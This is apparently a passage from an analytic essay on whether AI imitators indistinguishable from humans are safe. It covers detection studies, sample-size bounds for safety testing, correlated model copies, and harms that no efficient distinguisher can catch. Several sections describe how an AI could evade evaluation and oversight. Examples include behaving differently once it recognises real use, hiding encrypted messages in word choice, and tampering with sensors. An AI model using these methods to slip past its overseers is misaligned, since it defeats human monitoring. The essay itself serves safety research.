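Machines have since become much better than people at telling which witness is human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The programs had to pick the conversation in each pair that had the human witness. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for text to which a language model would assign high probability, was right in 89%, an advantage of 0.79. When it had to label single conversations,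 it was right 77% of the time, an advantage of about 0.55. DistilBERT, a small language model that Hager and colleagues trained on conversations from the same set, reached 78%. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, also reached 78%, without any such training.

The persona prompt worked almost as well on the general-purpose models as on people. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% without a persona to 59% with one, and the human interrogators' fell from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's hardly changed. But GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, presumably because a 1960s program doesn't write like a modern language model, while Opus 4.6 identified it every time. A detector that combined the two could beat both, and the definition covers that detector too, along with every other one that fits in the budget.

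Hager and colleagues note that the best detectors are newer than the models they were detecting and may have been trained on such models' output. The figures therefore may not carry over to newer imitators. But given a few hundred words, a commercially available program can tell the conversations of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's test from a person's most of the time. It is hard to avoid the conclusion that those models are not computationally indistinguishable from the human witnesses on any useful budget.

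GPTZero detects habits of word choice, most of which are probably harmless, so being detected doesn't show that these models are dangerous.

### Tests of moral judgment

A Turing test could focus on the behavior that matters instead of style. *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, proposes a Moral Turing Test, which limits the conversation to moral questions. The machine passes if the interrogator can't tell it from a person. Because a machine might give itself away by being more moral than people, the paper also suggests a comparative version, in which a judge is shown what a human and the machine each did and says which was less moral. The machine passes if judges don't choose its actions more often than the human's. This is a one-sided standard like the one an earlier section considered as a repair to the definition, with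 the judges deciding what counts as better.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016) that a test based on imitation is open to deception, that a machine can pass it with inadequate reasoning, and that it may let a machine behave less morally than it is capable of behaving. They want designers to verify instead that the system's reasoning is transparent and reliably produces the intended behavior.

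Their objection about deception seems to me to be the strongest of the three.

A machine that knows it is answering moral questions for a judge can give the answers the judge likes, and the test does not tie those answers to how the machine would act. Verifying its reasoning, however, requires someone to specify what that reasoning should lead to, and avoiding that task was the main reason for using human behavior as the reference.

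*Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a modified version of the test. A representative sample of 299 American adults read pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without knowing that an AI had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written one evaluation in each pair, they identified which one significantly more often than chance. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they seemed superior.

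As with the 73% result, the judges could tell human from machine, but here they also worked out which was which. The test also covered only written opinions about other people's conduct. Many people write admirable moral opinions and behave badly, and a test on essays wouldn't distinguish them from anyone else.

### A test and a criterion

All of these experiments end, and then people use the system. Most of the criticism of Roko's essay on a strong form of the Turing test was about this point. Roko replied that an AI which acts human only while watched has failed the test. One commenter thought this confused a test with the thing it tests for. In the commenter's analogy, a bank tests applicants for trustworthiness, and someone passes, gets the job, steals everything within reach and flees. It would be strange to say that this person failed the test, because a test takes place before trustworthiness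 matters.

The commenter then supposes that the bank advertised the job both at a community college and on a private forum for con artists who are superb actors. The test would be almost worthless, and the bank would do better to stop advertising on the forum. In the AI case, the training method determines which kinds of system might end up taking the test. If developers use methods that could have produced something far beyond human ability and then try to restrict the result to imitating humans, they can't tell from a passed test whether the restriction worked or the system is only acting human.

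Another commenter complained that Roko's criterion was empty, because if the real test is whether the AI kills us when it gets the chance, then "an aligned AI passes" just means "an aligned AI is aligned". Roko replied that a human might also kill you when given the chance, and that the AI only has to do so with the same probability. He added that the idea is useful because we know from history what happens when you put millions of humans together. He is right about this, and the criterion isn't circular, because it refers to people, whom we know a lot about.

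The bank still needs some way to find out whether an applicant meets the criterion. Roko's best suggestion is to look at how the AI was made. He expects that a developer could find the smallest model that mimics a given human, and that such a model would have no room for exotic behavior like biding its time. Acting human in tests and differently elsewhere plausibly does take extra machinery. But nobody knows how to find the smallest model that fits, or how to recognize it, and training a large network to fit the data isn't a way to do either. He also says that a model wouldn't become superintelligent after deployment, because its training would be over. That is true of a frozen model but doesn't answer the objection, because a model can behave differently after deployment without changing, just as the con artist can after the interview.

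So a system can meet a criterion without anyone knowing it. A test gives some evidence of whether it does, and the strength of that evidence can partly be calculated.

### How many trials

If a judge is right with probability ½ + ε/2 in each game, the judge's advantage over guessing is ε. Over n independent games, the fraction of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). The estimated advantage is twice that fraction minus one, so its standard deviation is about 1/√n. This must be well below ε to distinguish the advantage from zero, so n must be well above 1/ε². About 4/ε² games are enough to measure the advantage to within ε at 95% confidence.

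| Advantage to detect | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 45 |
| 0.1 | about 400 |
| 0.01 | about 40,000 |
| 0.001 | about 4 million |

Forty thousand five-minute games, each with an interrogator and a human witness, would take about 6,700 hours of people's time. The result would be an estimate, to within 0.01, of one kind of judge's advantage in one kind of conversation.

The tester needs fewer trials if the human never does the thing in question. Suppose that H never reveals a customer's password. A single password in M's transcripts then shows that M differs from H, and the tester only needs enough trials to see one. If M fails at rate r, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−rn). That bound drops to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A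 thousand trials without a failure bound the rate near 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes three million. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same count as the number of queries an evaluator needs to find a rare failure with a chosen probability.

Detecting a difference of 0.001 in how often an AI and a human do something takes around 4 million trials if the human does it about half the time, but only 3,000 if the human never does it. This helps safety testing, because the worst harms are mostly things that the reference human never does. But an assistant that completes three million trials without a failure could still fail ten times a day if it has ten million conversations a day.

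### Rare in testing, common in use

The rule of 3/n also assumes that the trials come from the same distribution as the situations in which people will use the system. Srivastava considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in the evaluation and common in deployment. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested on drives that rarely include snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

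Suppose snow comes up in one test drive out of 10,000. A thousand test drives then have a 90% chance of including no snow. If they include none, the good car and the car that crashes in snow produce identical records, so any method of estimating the risk must be badly wrong about one of them. For cases where there are too few tests to expect the trigger (here, snow) to come up, Srivastava turns this into a lower bound on any evaluator's average error on whichever car it estimates less accurately. The bound grows with how common the trigger is in deployment and how much harm it does there. In terms of the definition, the unsafe car's advantage is at most 0.0001 over the test drives but can be close to 1 over the buyer's drives.

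Choosing each query based on all the earlier answers doesn't necessarily help, since Srivastava proves a similar bound for evaluators who do this. The proof places the triggers at random, so every query has the same small chance of hitting one, and the answers give no clue about where the triggers are until a query hits one.

That is a worst case, and real triggers are probably not scattered at random. Anyone who thinks of snow can test in snow, and much of the skill in testing is thinking of such conditions. The assumption is closer to the truth for the applicant from the con artists' forum. If a model can tell an evaluation from real use, its trigger is the appearance of real use, which is rare in testing and common afterwards.

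Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing on records of real use, since the trials then come from the right source and the 3/n rule applies again. But they have to deploy the system first and accept whatever it does in the meantime. Replaying old conversations to a new model avoids that, provided the new model can't tell a replay from a live conversation. This is harder for long tasks, because a replayed environment has to respond sensibly when the new model does something the old one didn't.

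## How far does indistinguishable behavior guarantee similar outcomes?

An indistinguishability test compares transcripts, but people care about what happens afterwards, such as whether a bank stays open or a war starts. A limit on how well the allowed distinguishers can tell AI transcripts from human ones also limits the difference in the probability of such an outcome, provided that the process leading from transcript to outcome counts as one of those distinguishers.

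Suppose an AI system advises a central bank. A committee reads the advice and sets an interest rate, and firms and households react. Call this whole process W. Let C be a procedure that reads the result and outputs 1 if some event E has happened, for example if unemployment has passed 10%. Running W and then C turns a transcript into one bit, and a distinguisher does nothing more than that. If W and C together take at most t steps, the definition therefore gives

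|Pr[E with M as adviser] − Pr[E with H as adviser]| ≤ ε

This is the argument about checkable events again, with an event that happens outside the transcript.

The bound also requires W to react only to what the transcript records about the adviser. If a newspaper prints whichever report arrives first, an imitator that writes in a second gets every front page, even though its words are what the human would have written an hour later. The world also acts as the environment Z, because it chooses what to ask next, so the definition has to cover every situation the world can put the imitator in.

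The world's size matters only because the definition considers distinguishers with limited computation. If the total variation distance between the transcripts were at most ε in every environment, the probability of any outcome would differ by at most ε, however large the world, because processing a sample never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. But if the bound applies only to t-step distinguishers, a world that computes for more than t steps might react to a difference that none of them can detect.

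A procedure that takes little compute can replace a full simulation of W if it predicts from the transcript whether E will happen. If it errs with probability at most δ on each source, the bound becomes ε + 2δ. This works for events close to the transcript, such as whether a customer gets a refund. For a recession or a war, even the best forecasts are often wrong, so δ is too large for the bound to mean much. In those cases, the computation needed to simulate W has to be counted.

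### Replacing the people who run the world

In *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, Roko imagines replacing people with accurate AI copies one at a time, starting at the top. The people not yet replaced and the rest of the world act as a detector, so if a replacement changed the distribution of outcomes, the change would distinguish the copy from the person. Since Roko assumes that copies fool every detector within the budget, no replacement changes the distribution, and AI ends up running the world with the same distribution of outcomes as before.

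This is the hybrid argument with people as the components. It works only if the detector can simulate the world within its computational limit. The earlier estimate that eight billion people perform about 2.5 × 10^32 operations a year assumed 10^15 operations a second for each brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thinks it more likely than not that this rate is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. With Roko's limit of 10^30 operations, the proof fails because its detector would need about 250 times the limit. The limit of 10^35 in the other copy of his essay avoids this problem.

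The answer doesn't depend much on the 10^15 estimate. Carlsmith finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible for a brain, so a year of the world's thinking would take between 2.5 × 10^30 and 2.5 × 10^34 operations, still above one limit and below the other. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second, in which case the world would exceed both limits. These figures leave out computers. They also leave out weather, crops and viruses, which affect outcomes but have no obvious FLOP count. If the copies think a thousand times as fast as people, then at 10^15 a calendar year of their world takes about 2.5 × 10^35 operations, which is over the larger limit.

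Roko's proof also needs a value for ε, which the essay doesn't give. If replacing one person can shift the probability of some outcome by up to ε, replacing all eight billion can shift it by up to 8 × 10^9 × ε. To keep the total shift below 0.01, ε has to be at most about 1.25 × 10^−12. If only the 10,000 most powerful people were replaced, ε could be as large as 10^−6.

The essay's wording suggests a much larger ε. Roko's detector has to "statistically discriminate" between many runs of the human and many runs of the machine, all within one computing budget. If the detector is the whole world, 10^35 operations are enough for about 400 one-year runs. The standard error on the frequency of an event that happens in about half of them is 2.5 percentage points, so a swap that changed the event's probability by 2 percentage points would usually go undetected. Eight billion undetected shifts could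 add up to any outcome. Detecting a shift of 10^−12 in such an event's probability would take around 10^24 runs.

The proof can be repaired by assuming directly that each copy's advantage on a single run of the world is at most 10^−12. The conclusion then follows without any measurement, but this is a very strong assumption about any machine that people will actually build. One commenter estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would pass even the 10^30 version without help from an existing superintelligence, because there are so many possible detectors.

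Roko anticipates the objection that a detector the size of the world is excessive for checking a copy of Donald Trump or Einstein. He expects a "local interface" around each person to work roughly as well, though it would make the proof less clean. This is plausible for most differences, since anyone in the room can tell if a copy of a calm person keeps starting fights. But it adds the assumption that whatever eventually changes the outcome is also easy to detect up close, which is false for differences that are tiny in each copy but large in total.

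### Catastrophes rarer than ε

Suppose a human causes a catastrophe in one of every 10^9 decisions and ε is 10^−3 for a single decision. The bound then allows the imitator a rate of 10^−3 + 10^−9, or about one in a thousand. Over a million decisions, the human causes 0.001 catastrophes on average, while the imitator may average up to 1,000. A distinguisher that outputs "AI" whenever it sees a catastrophe has an advantage of 10^−3, which does not exceed ε, so the imitator still meets the definition.

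In the earlier example, a thousand fast copies of a careful official took two million decisions a day, and 200 of those decisions were disastrous even with ε at zero. An ε of 0.001 per decision would allow up to 2,000 more disastrous decisions a day. The possible harm also depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If a single decision could kill everyone, an ε of 0.001 would allow the expected number of deaths per decision to differ by up to eight million.

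The bound permits this, but a real imitator might do far better. If a distinguisher can tell it from the human mostly by its odd phrasing, it may cause catastrophes no more often than the human does. Training on a million recorded human decisions without a catastrophe also favors imitators whose own rate is below roughly one in a million, at least in the kinds of situation the records cover. It does not favor lowering the rate further, to one in a billion.

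An ε of 10^−3 is worth much more if it applies to a longer transcript. Suppose it holds for a transcript of a million decisions. The human causes at least one catastrophe in such a transcript with probability about 0.001, so the imitator does so with probability at most 0.002. That is close to human. But to guarantee it by the hybrid argument, the imitator's advantage on each decision has to be at most 10^−9. And by the 3/n rule, a tester who wants to confirm a catastrophe rate of one in a billion needs three billion decisions without one. (Guarantees that limit the ratio of the two rates, which a later section covers, deal with rare harm more directly.)

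### A million slightly biased votes

Differences too small to detect in one imitator can also decide outcomes that involve no catastrophe. Suppose a human votes yes on a motion half the time, and a million copies each vote yes independently with probability 50.1%. The advantage in distinguishing any one copy from the human is 0.001. The copies cast an average of 501,000 yes votes, with a standard deviation of 500, so a tie is two standard deviations below the average. They pass the motion about 98% of the time, while a million independent voters who behaved like the human would pass it half the time.

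The hybrid argument gives no protection here, because its bound is a million times 0.001, or 1,000, and a probability can't change by more than 1. For smaller groups, it overstates the danger. The lean grows in proportion to the number of voters n, but the random noise grows only in proportion to √n, so 10,000 of these copies would pass the motion only 58% of the time. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) makes the same point with a biased coin. Under the hybrid bound, 1/ε tosses could be enough to detect a bias of ε, but it takes about 1/ε², which is a million tosses for ε = 0.001.

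A tester needs about as many trial votes as there will be voters to notice the copies' lean before the election. To keep each side's chance of winning the million-voter election within one percentage point of even, each copy's probability of voting for a given side would have to be accurate to about one part in 80,000.

The damage depends on all the errors having the same sign. If half the copies leaned toward yes by 0.1% and half toward no, the vote would be even again. Yudkowsky's worry about simulated brains, in the Arbital article on faithful simulation, also depends on errors that all go in one direction. In his example, every simulated synapse releases slightly more serotonin, whereas harmless noise would make some release more and others less.

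Yudkowsky wanted local tests because testing whole simulated brains might mean creating millions of people and killing them seconds later. He hoped that an AI could check neurons and synapses in patches of up to two cortical columns (small blocks of cortex) and be confident about the rest. Testing each patch separately can't justify that confidence if the test ignores errors of 0.1%. Averaging the errors across a very large number of patches could justify it, but we would have to know which average matters, and that is much harder to work out for a brain than for a vote count.

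Copies of a single model have identical weights, so they share any bias. Mixing models from several companies may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% would have a correlation of 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is better evidence, because it corrects for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone. It still finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that the trend is stronger in models tuned to follow instructions.

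### From one sample to many

The calculations for rare harms and for votes both start with the difference for one copy and add it up across copies. They would be wrong if many transcripts together could show a large difference that left no detectable trace in a single transcript.

Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, prove that this can happen. For any number k (within a polynomial limit), they construct a source whose samples look random to every efficient algorithm that gets k of them, but not to one that gets k + 1. Each sample is a random point on the graph of a fixed polynomial of degree k over a finite field. The polynomial's value at zero always lies in a particular half of the field. Because the polynomial has k + 1 coefficients, k points reveal nothing about that value, while k + 1 points determine it. An algorithm with k + 1 points can therefore compute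 the value and check which half it is in. For points from the source it is always the same half, and for random points either half is about equally likely.

An imitator built like this would pass for human over k conversations but could be detected with one more. But the result doesn't apply to the definition of a safe imitator used here. The budget t limits only running time, so the allowed distinguishers include one with the curve written into its program. That distinguisher needs only one point, which it checks against the curve. Goldreich and Sudan note that for distinguishers of this kind, indistinguishability on one sample always extends to many. It also extends if efficient algorithms can generate samples from both sources. So the bound of nε holds for independent copies, provided the budget also covers the other transcripts.

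Human testers are in a weaker position because they don't know the curve. They can run the imitator as often as they like, but they can't produce new samples of the human on demand, so they don't meet the other condition either. For them, the theorem shows that a test on k transcripts doesn't settle what a test on k + 1 would show. But the example is contrived, and there is no particular reason to expect a trained imitator to behave like a hidden polynomial.

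A more serious limitation is that the samples in Goldreich and Sudan's theorem, like those in Marcussen and colleagues' bounds, are all independent.

### Copies that act at once

Suppose that 10,000 people each manage an investment fund, and that each has a 1% chance on any day of panicking and selling everything. If they panic independently, about 100 of them sell on a typical day, give or take 10, and the effect on the market is small. The chance that all of them sell on the same day is 0.01^10,000, or one in 10^20,000.

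Suppose 10,000 human traders, who each panic and sell independently with probability 1% per day, are replaced by 10,000 copies of an imitator that panics with the same probability. If all the copies use the same random numbers, they all sell together on about one day in 100, and none of them sell on the other days. The average is still 100 sales per day, but the market crashes two or three times a year.

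Each copy's record has exactly the same distribution as a human manager's, so the total variation distance is zero and even a distinguisher with unlimited computation has no advantage from one copy's record. Anyone who compares several copies' records can detect the difference with almost no computation. Two independent people would make different choices on about 2% of days, so they have only a 5% chance of agreeing on every one of 150 days. Two copies always agree, so observing both for 150 days gives an advantage of about 0.95. An observer of all 10,000 copies needs only one day, because either all of them will sell or none will.

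Roko's proof in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* doesn't cover this case, even though the world in it interacts with all the copies at once. When he swaps in the second copy, the first is already part of the rest of the world, so a detector that contains the first copy could detect that the two always agree. The swap is therefore safe only if a detector with the same random numbers can't distinguish the second copy from the person it replaces. His assumption doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns separate runs of one person and one machine.

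Cryptographers ran into the same gap. Canetti and Rabin, in *Universal Composition with Joint State*, consider systems that run many instances of a protocol with some shared state and randomness, such as a common public-key infrastructure. They wanted to analyze each instance alone and then apply a composition theorem to the whole system. The known theorems didn't apply because they all assumed that the instances had separate internal states and made independent random choices.

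A commenter on Roko's essay raised a version of this problem, comparing a group of AIs to a sandpile that looks stable as grains are added one by one, then collapses. Roko answered that each AI has the same distribution of outputs as its human, so the group will too, just as a thousand piles of sand from one well-mixed batch differ slightly but all fall within the same distribution. He is right if the copies make their random choices independently, as "well-mixed" assumes, but 10,000 managers sharing one source of random numbers would not.

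### Shared news and shared habits

Giving each copy its own random numbers is easy and fixes the example as stated, but a more likely cause of correlation remains: the copies all react the same way to the same event. Suppose each copy always panic-sells on a certain kind of news, which comes on 1% of days. A distinguisher given only the record of sales still has no advantage, because each copy sells on a random-looking 1% of days. A distinguisher that is also given the news, and can recognize the kind that triggers selling, has an advantage of about 0.01 on an average day. If the class of environments includes one that always supplies that news, the advantage is 0.99.

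Testing copies one at a time is enough if the copies use separate random numbers and the bound on each copy's difference from a human holds in the worst case over everything it might read. If that bound is ε, the hybrid argument limits the difference between a group of n copies and a group of n independent humans to nε. A bound that holds only on average over typical days guarantees very little about the group on the worst day.

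Language models do show a lot of this kind of correlation. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran markets in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors across the questions was about 0.70. On a given question, the ten copies tended to be all right or all wrong. To say how much information the group really has, Begin and colleagues use the formula

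effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between any two. For ten copies and ρ = 0.70 it gives about 1.4, and however many copies one adds, it never goes above 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. The experiment agreed. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were all right 66% to 70% of the time, against 70% for one copy alone.

The effect comes partly from training. A version of another model trained only on example answers had an error correlation of 0.56, and further training toward answers that people or models prefer raised this to 0.80. Combining models from different developers lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to a little over two independent ones.

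These results don't show that the copies depart from human behavior, because Begin and colleagues didn't measure people. Their questions target common misconceptions, so people would probably get many of the same ones wrong. Ten copies of one person would agree with each other even more than ten different people would. Whether a correlation of 0.70 counts against an imitator depends on whether we compare it with one person asked ten times or with ten different people, and we usually ask ten people because they differ.

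Groups can also develop habits that their members don't show when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a game in which random pairs each picked a name and scored points if they matched. Each copy remembered only its own last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. The groups still settled on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds. With only two names to choose from, the copies' first picks showed no significant preference, yet the groups settled on one of the names much more often than the other.

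Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how copies react to their memories. After one history of two mismatches, a copy chose the letter M 85% of the time, but after the same history with M and Q swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. So each copy did have a bias, but it appeared only in situations that the group created. A test of single copies could have found it by including those histories among its inputs. Whether the definition catches such a bias again depends on which environments it covers, and choosing them is hard because nobody knows which histories a group will produce until it has run.

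### What a test of joint behavior needs

The straightforward way to cover groups is to treat the whole group of copies as the imitator. The environment sends the copies the same news at the same moment and lets them talk to one another, and the distinguisher sees a single transcript of every copy's inputs and outputs, with their timing. The reference has to be a group of people in the same jobs, because human managers also read the same news and panic together to some extent. A test that compared the copies with people acting independently would fail them even if they panicked together no more often than people do.

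By the earlier estimate, measuring an advantage to within 0.01 takes about 40,000 trials. If each trial of such a test involves 10,000 people, the test requires 400 million human sessions, compared with 40,000 for a test of one copy at a time.

Testing pairs of copies takes much less work than watching all of them together, and it answers part of the question. The spread in how many copies sell on a given day depends only on how often each one sells and on the correlation ρ between pairs. For 10,000 copies that each sell on 1% of days, the standard deviation is about 10 if ρ is zero and about 100 if ρ is 0.01. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity strays far from its average, 1,000 or more copies sell at once on at most about 1.2% of days if ρ is 0.01, and on at most about 0.012% if ρ is zero. Showing that ρ is small therefore rules out frequent mass sales.

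Showing it still takes a lot of data. Two independent managers panic on the same day about once in 10,000 days, and two with a correlation of 0.01 do so about twice. Over 60,000 days, the first pair would panic together about 6 times and the second about 12, which is just enough to tell them apart. Watching more pairs on the same day adds less information than the number of pairs suggests, because all the managers read the same news. Sixty thousand trading days is about 240 years, so the tester would have to use simulated news.

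The tester also has to compare the right pairs. If a bank uses models from several companies, hoping they will fail at different times, the tester has to measure the correlation between different companies' models as well. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, and warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is. Testing two copies that never communicate also reveals little about 10,000 that do. In the naming game, the bias arose from the copies' exchanges, so a tester would have to run increasingly large groups and check whether the correlation grows with group size.

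## Which harms are invisible to every efficient distinguisher?

A tester who watched enough copies of an imitator for long enough could detect every harm described so far. Other harms stay hidden however many transcripts the tester collects and however small ε is. The damage depends on information the distinguisher lacks or on more computation than its budget allows.

### A key that somebody else can compute

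Suppose someone asks the reference human for a secret key to protect their files. The human tosses a coin 256 times and writes down the results. The imitator takes a 128-bit seed s, stretches it to 256 bits with a pseudorandom generator G, and hands over G(s). An eavesdropper also has s.

Without the seed s, a distinguisher sees 256 bits that look random in both cases, so its advantage is tiny, say 10^−24. If the imitator derives a fresh key from s for each customer, the hybrid argument limits the advantage over a million keys to 10^−18. But Eve can open the files of every customer who uses the imitator's keys, because she can run G on s herself. She can only guess the human's key, and each guess is right with probability 2^−256.

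The proof that similar transcripts lead to similar outcomes still holds here, because it treats the world as one of the distinguishers, and this world includes Eve. A distinguisher whose program contains s could compute G(s), compare it with the key and output "AI" if they match. This would take very little time and give an advantage of 1 − 2^−256. The definition allows such a distinguisher because the budget t limits only running time.

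The result therefore depends on whether the seed or the distinguisher comes first. Let r stand for 256 fair coin tosses. A good generator satisfies

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]| ≤ ε

for every D within the budget, provided that s is drawn at random after D is fixed. It is also true that for every s there is a distinguisher, the one that contains s, with an advantage of almost 1. These statements don't conflict, because that distinguisher is useless against any other seed. An imitator with one fixed seed fails the definition of indistinguishability as stated earlier, which covers every program of at most t steps, including programs that nobody but Eve could write. For the key to escape every distinguisher, the seed has to be chosen afterwards.

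One could use the stricter reading, in which the seed is fixed before the detector is chosen. The transfer proof then holds, because the imitator with the leaked seed counts as distinguishable. Roko's *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* uses this reading, since its detector may include any people within the budget, and Eve is a person. But assuming that no detector can tell the copy from the human then means also assuming that nobody holds such a seed, which no tester without the seed can check.

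Software that runs language models usually uses a pseudorandom generator to pick each word. Anyone with the model, the conversation and the generator's seed could in principle recompute a key that the model had made up. A company that logged its seeds to help reproduce bugs could therefore unintentionally gain the ability to recompute its customers' keys.

Something similar happened with ordinary cryptographic software. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014.

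### Messages in the choice of words

Steganography is hiding a message inside something innocent so that nobody suspects it is there. Suppose a person writes "big" half the time and "large" the other half. An imitator can encrypt a message into bits that look like coin tosses, then write "big" for each 0 and "large" for each 1. After 200 such choices, a reader with the decryption key has 25 characters of hidden text. To everyone else, the word choices have the same distribution as the person's.

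Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, define a scheme as secure if its output is computationally indistinguishable from ordinary messages. They prove that such schemes exist if one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography already depends on that assumption, so we can't expect better detectors to eventually make hidden messages impossible.

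Christiano concludes from this that, in general, changing a distribution in an important way takes less computation than detecting the change. An attacker only has to pick one change, while someone checking has to consider every way the distribution could have changed. He thinks this gives the attacker a huge advantage in theory.

He applied the same point to the standard he had proposed on Arbital, that an "equally competent" distinguisher should judge a simulated brain. He conceded that even an equally smart judge may fail to tell a bad simulation from a good one, and gave steganography as a deliberately simple example. No distinguisher can detect the encoded message, but a simulation is bad if it sends secret messages the original would never have sent.

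Giving the judge more computing power than the imitator doesn't help much unless the gap is exponential. Suppose the message is encrypted with a 128-bit key and the judge can test one key per operation, which is generous. Roko's smaller budget of 10^30 operations would cover about three keys in every billion, and the larger budget of 10^35 would cover about three in every ten thousand. Moving to 256-bit keys would take the imitator almost no extra computation and reduce the larger budget's share to about one in 10^42.

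An imitator could send someone encrypted messages without first asking to set up encryption, a request that would give it away. Many people publish public keys, which let anyone send them encrypted messages. An imitator that had read such a key online could use it, and the key's owner could try their private key on whatever the imitator published, perhaps looking for valuable information.

A better objection is that hidden bits have to match the statistics of the data they replace. The lowest-order bits of a photograph aren't uniformly random, so a judge who knows what photographs look like can notice if encrypted data has replaced them. Likewise, if the person writes "big" 70% of the time, a half-and-half mixture gives the judge an advantage of 0.2 on each choice. This catches clumsy hiding, but an imitator that has learned exactly how often the person uses each word can match those frequencies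 while hiding a message. A smaller ε on ordinary behavior may therefore also make it better at hiding messages.

### Why the imitator can't prove its innocence

A judge that can't detect a problem might ask the imitator to show that there isn't one. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer that rewards an agent for its outputs. In one example, the agent should output a random string, and the overseer wants to be sure that the string isn't the result of applying a one-way function to an input that begins with 111. Even an overseer smarter than the agent can't tell from the string which case it is, so it can't reward the agent for doing what it was asked.

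The article gives part of a solved Sudoku puzzle as another example of the same difficulty, because an overseer may be unable to tell whether a few filled-in squares belong to a complete solution. A comment on the article points out that the Sudoku agent can justify its answer, which it could do by showing the rest of the grid, but that an agent has no comparable way to justify a random string or a picture without a hidden message. In those cases a short proof exists only if the output is bad, namely the hidden input or the decryption key, and an agent that has hidden something has no reason to supply it.

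For secret keys, the user can avoid the problem by tossing a coin for each of the imitator's 256 bits and flipping the bit if the coin lands heads. The resulting key is random even if Eve knows everything the imitator did, but the same method can't make a legal contract safe. The article also considers requiring the agent to choose its action provably at random, though it notes that this doesn't seem to generalize to very different problems.

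### Numbers that pass for prime

A difference may be detectable in principle even though no one knows a test that detects it. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, gives an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random a below n and dividing a^n by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails after a try or two.

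The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a although they aren't prime. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. A number n passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and, for each prime factor p, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

ARC worries about an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show and chooses actions whose predicted readings look good. The readings may look good because people are happy or because someone has tampered with the cameras. If the AI's prediction resembled the Fermat test, both causes would lead to the same "pass", and nothing in the prediction would distinguish them. ARC suggests that such an AI could be said not to know whether it was tampering.

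Searching for unusual cases makes the problem much worse. There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a random number that passes the Fermat test is a Carmichael number about once in 1,800 times. But suppose we need a number with an extra property that every Carmichael number has and only one prime in 10,000 has. Then about 8 primes and all 43 Carmichael numbers qualify, so more than 80% of the numbers we find are not prime. Likewise, an AI that searches for a plan that meets demanding conditions could find mostly harmful ones, even if harmful plans are very rare among ordinary plans.

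The Rabin-Miller test is a better test for primes because it also checks smaller powers of a. Both 2^560 and 2^280 leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 2^140 leaves 67. Since 67 squared is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If n is prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo n are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime.

The definition of indistinguishability covers every efficient distinguisher, so it covered this test before anyone knew about it. According to ARC, Carmichael numbers passed every available test until the 1970s, but they would have failed the definition even then. With Eve's key, however, no future discovery about pseudorandom generators would help the tester if the generator really is secure.

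ARC hopes that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. It knows of no function for which two clearly different mechanisms give the same result and no known algorithm can tell them apart. Still, the post's author gives "maybe a 20% chance" that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One reason for doubt is that a training process might find the Fermat test without finding the more complex tests that correct it. This seems to me to describe testers' situation correctly, since they only run the tests they have.

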